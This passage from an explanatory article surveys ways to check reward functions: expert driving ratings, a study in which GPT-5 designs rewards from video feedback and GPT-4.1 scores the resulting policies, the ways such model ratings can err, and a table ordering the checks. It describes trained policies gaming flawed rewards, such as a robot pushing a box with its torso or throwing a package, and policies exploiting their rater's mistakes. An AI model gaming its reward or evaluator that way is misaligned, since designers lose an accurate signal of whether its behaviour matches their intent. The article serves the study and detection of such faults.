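
The experts also watched the car drive under their own reward functions in each newly proposed environment and rated the driving from 1 to 7. In some of the scenes they rated as the clearest failures, the car violated none of the seven criteria, though in several it narrowly avoided a collision. A program that searched only for violations would have missed these scenes, and a designer who looked only at the number of violations would have thought the driving was faultless.

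Ratings can reveal faults that nobody listed in advance. But they depend on the rater's taste, and no one can watch a car in all 91,000 of He and Dragan's deployment environments.

### Ratings by a vision-language model

Automated reward design needs far more ratings than people can supply, so some researchers get them from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-5 a written instruction, such as to walk to a package and push it gently to a target. GPT-5 divides the task into steps and writes several reward functions. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and GPT-5 scores videos of the resulting behaviour, describes the failures and revises the best reward function. This cycle runs five times.

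To judge the final policies, the researchers sent five videos of each to a different model, GPT-4.1, which rated every video four times for how well it matched the instruction. They rescaled the ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. They also recorded how often each policy passed the benchmark's own success test, such as whether the package reached the target.

The two measures can differ widely. On the package task, an early policy always succeeded but had an alignment rating of only 0.30, because the robot leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. Later revisions raised the rating to 0.68. The Reward Design Agent's rating averaged 0.70 over four humanoid tasks, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, an earlier method in which the language model receives only numerical results. Eureka's success rate was slightly higher, but its policies sometimes threw the package to the target.

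Several things could make these ratings wrong:

- **Shared errors.** The Reward Design Agent keeps the reward functions whose videos GPT-5 scores highest. If GPT-4.1 makes similar mistakes, its ratings will favour the Reward Design Agent over Eureka, which never selects on video scores.
- **Repeated errors.** Averaging four ratings reduces random variation, but does nothing about a mistake the model makes every time.
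- **Invisible faults.** A video may not show how hard a robot is pressing on a box, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the models' grasp of fine visual detail is imperfect.
- **Rare faults.** A policy that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of showing no failure in five videos.
- **Gaps in the instruction.** The model compares the behaviour with the text, so a robot may get full marks while doing something the writer forgot to forbid.

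Adding video analysis to an improved version of Eureka raised the success rate on two tasks from 0.55 to 0.83, a result that doesn't depend on GPT-4.1. The videos therefore seem to have helped GPT-5 write better reward functions, even if the alignment ratings are somewhat inflated.

Researchers could also test such a rater in an experiment with a hidden true reward. They would train policies with known regret, have the rater score videos of them, and check whether policies with higher regret get lower scores. The policies should include some that the rater helped to select, since those are the most likely to exploit its mistakes.

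### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the formula, because a designer can then fix an obvious fault before paying for a training run. All the checks should come before the robot operates in the real world. In Turner's example, a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. The designers can correct the formula at once, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

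| Step | What it requires | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the formula with a list of outcomes that matter | The formula and the list | Missing or double-counted outcomes, among those on the list |
| 2. Score pairs of trajectories and gambles | Clear human preferences in those cases | Wrong rankings and excessive risk-taking in those cases |
| 3. Bound the regret | Plausible true rewards, a model of the environment and a planner | Regret above the bound, if the true reward is one of those the bound covers |
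| 4. Count violations in new environments | A simulator, an optimiser and agreed criteria | Listed failures in the environments tested |
| 5. Have people rate the behaviour | Videos and the raters' time | Visible faults in those videos, including unlisted ones |
| 6. Have a model rate many more videos | A model whose ratings agree with people's | Common visible faults that the model can recognise |

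In step 2, a designer with many ranked pairs can summarise the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Step 4 needs a random sample of environments to estimate how common failures are, as well as environments chosen to expose them. If a check fails, the designer should revise the formula and restart from step 1, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. Steps 4 to 6 then need new environments.
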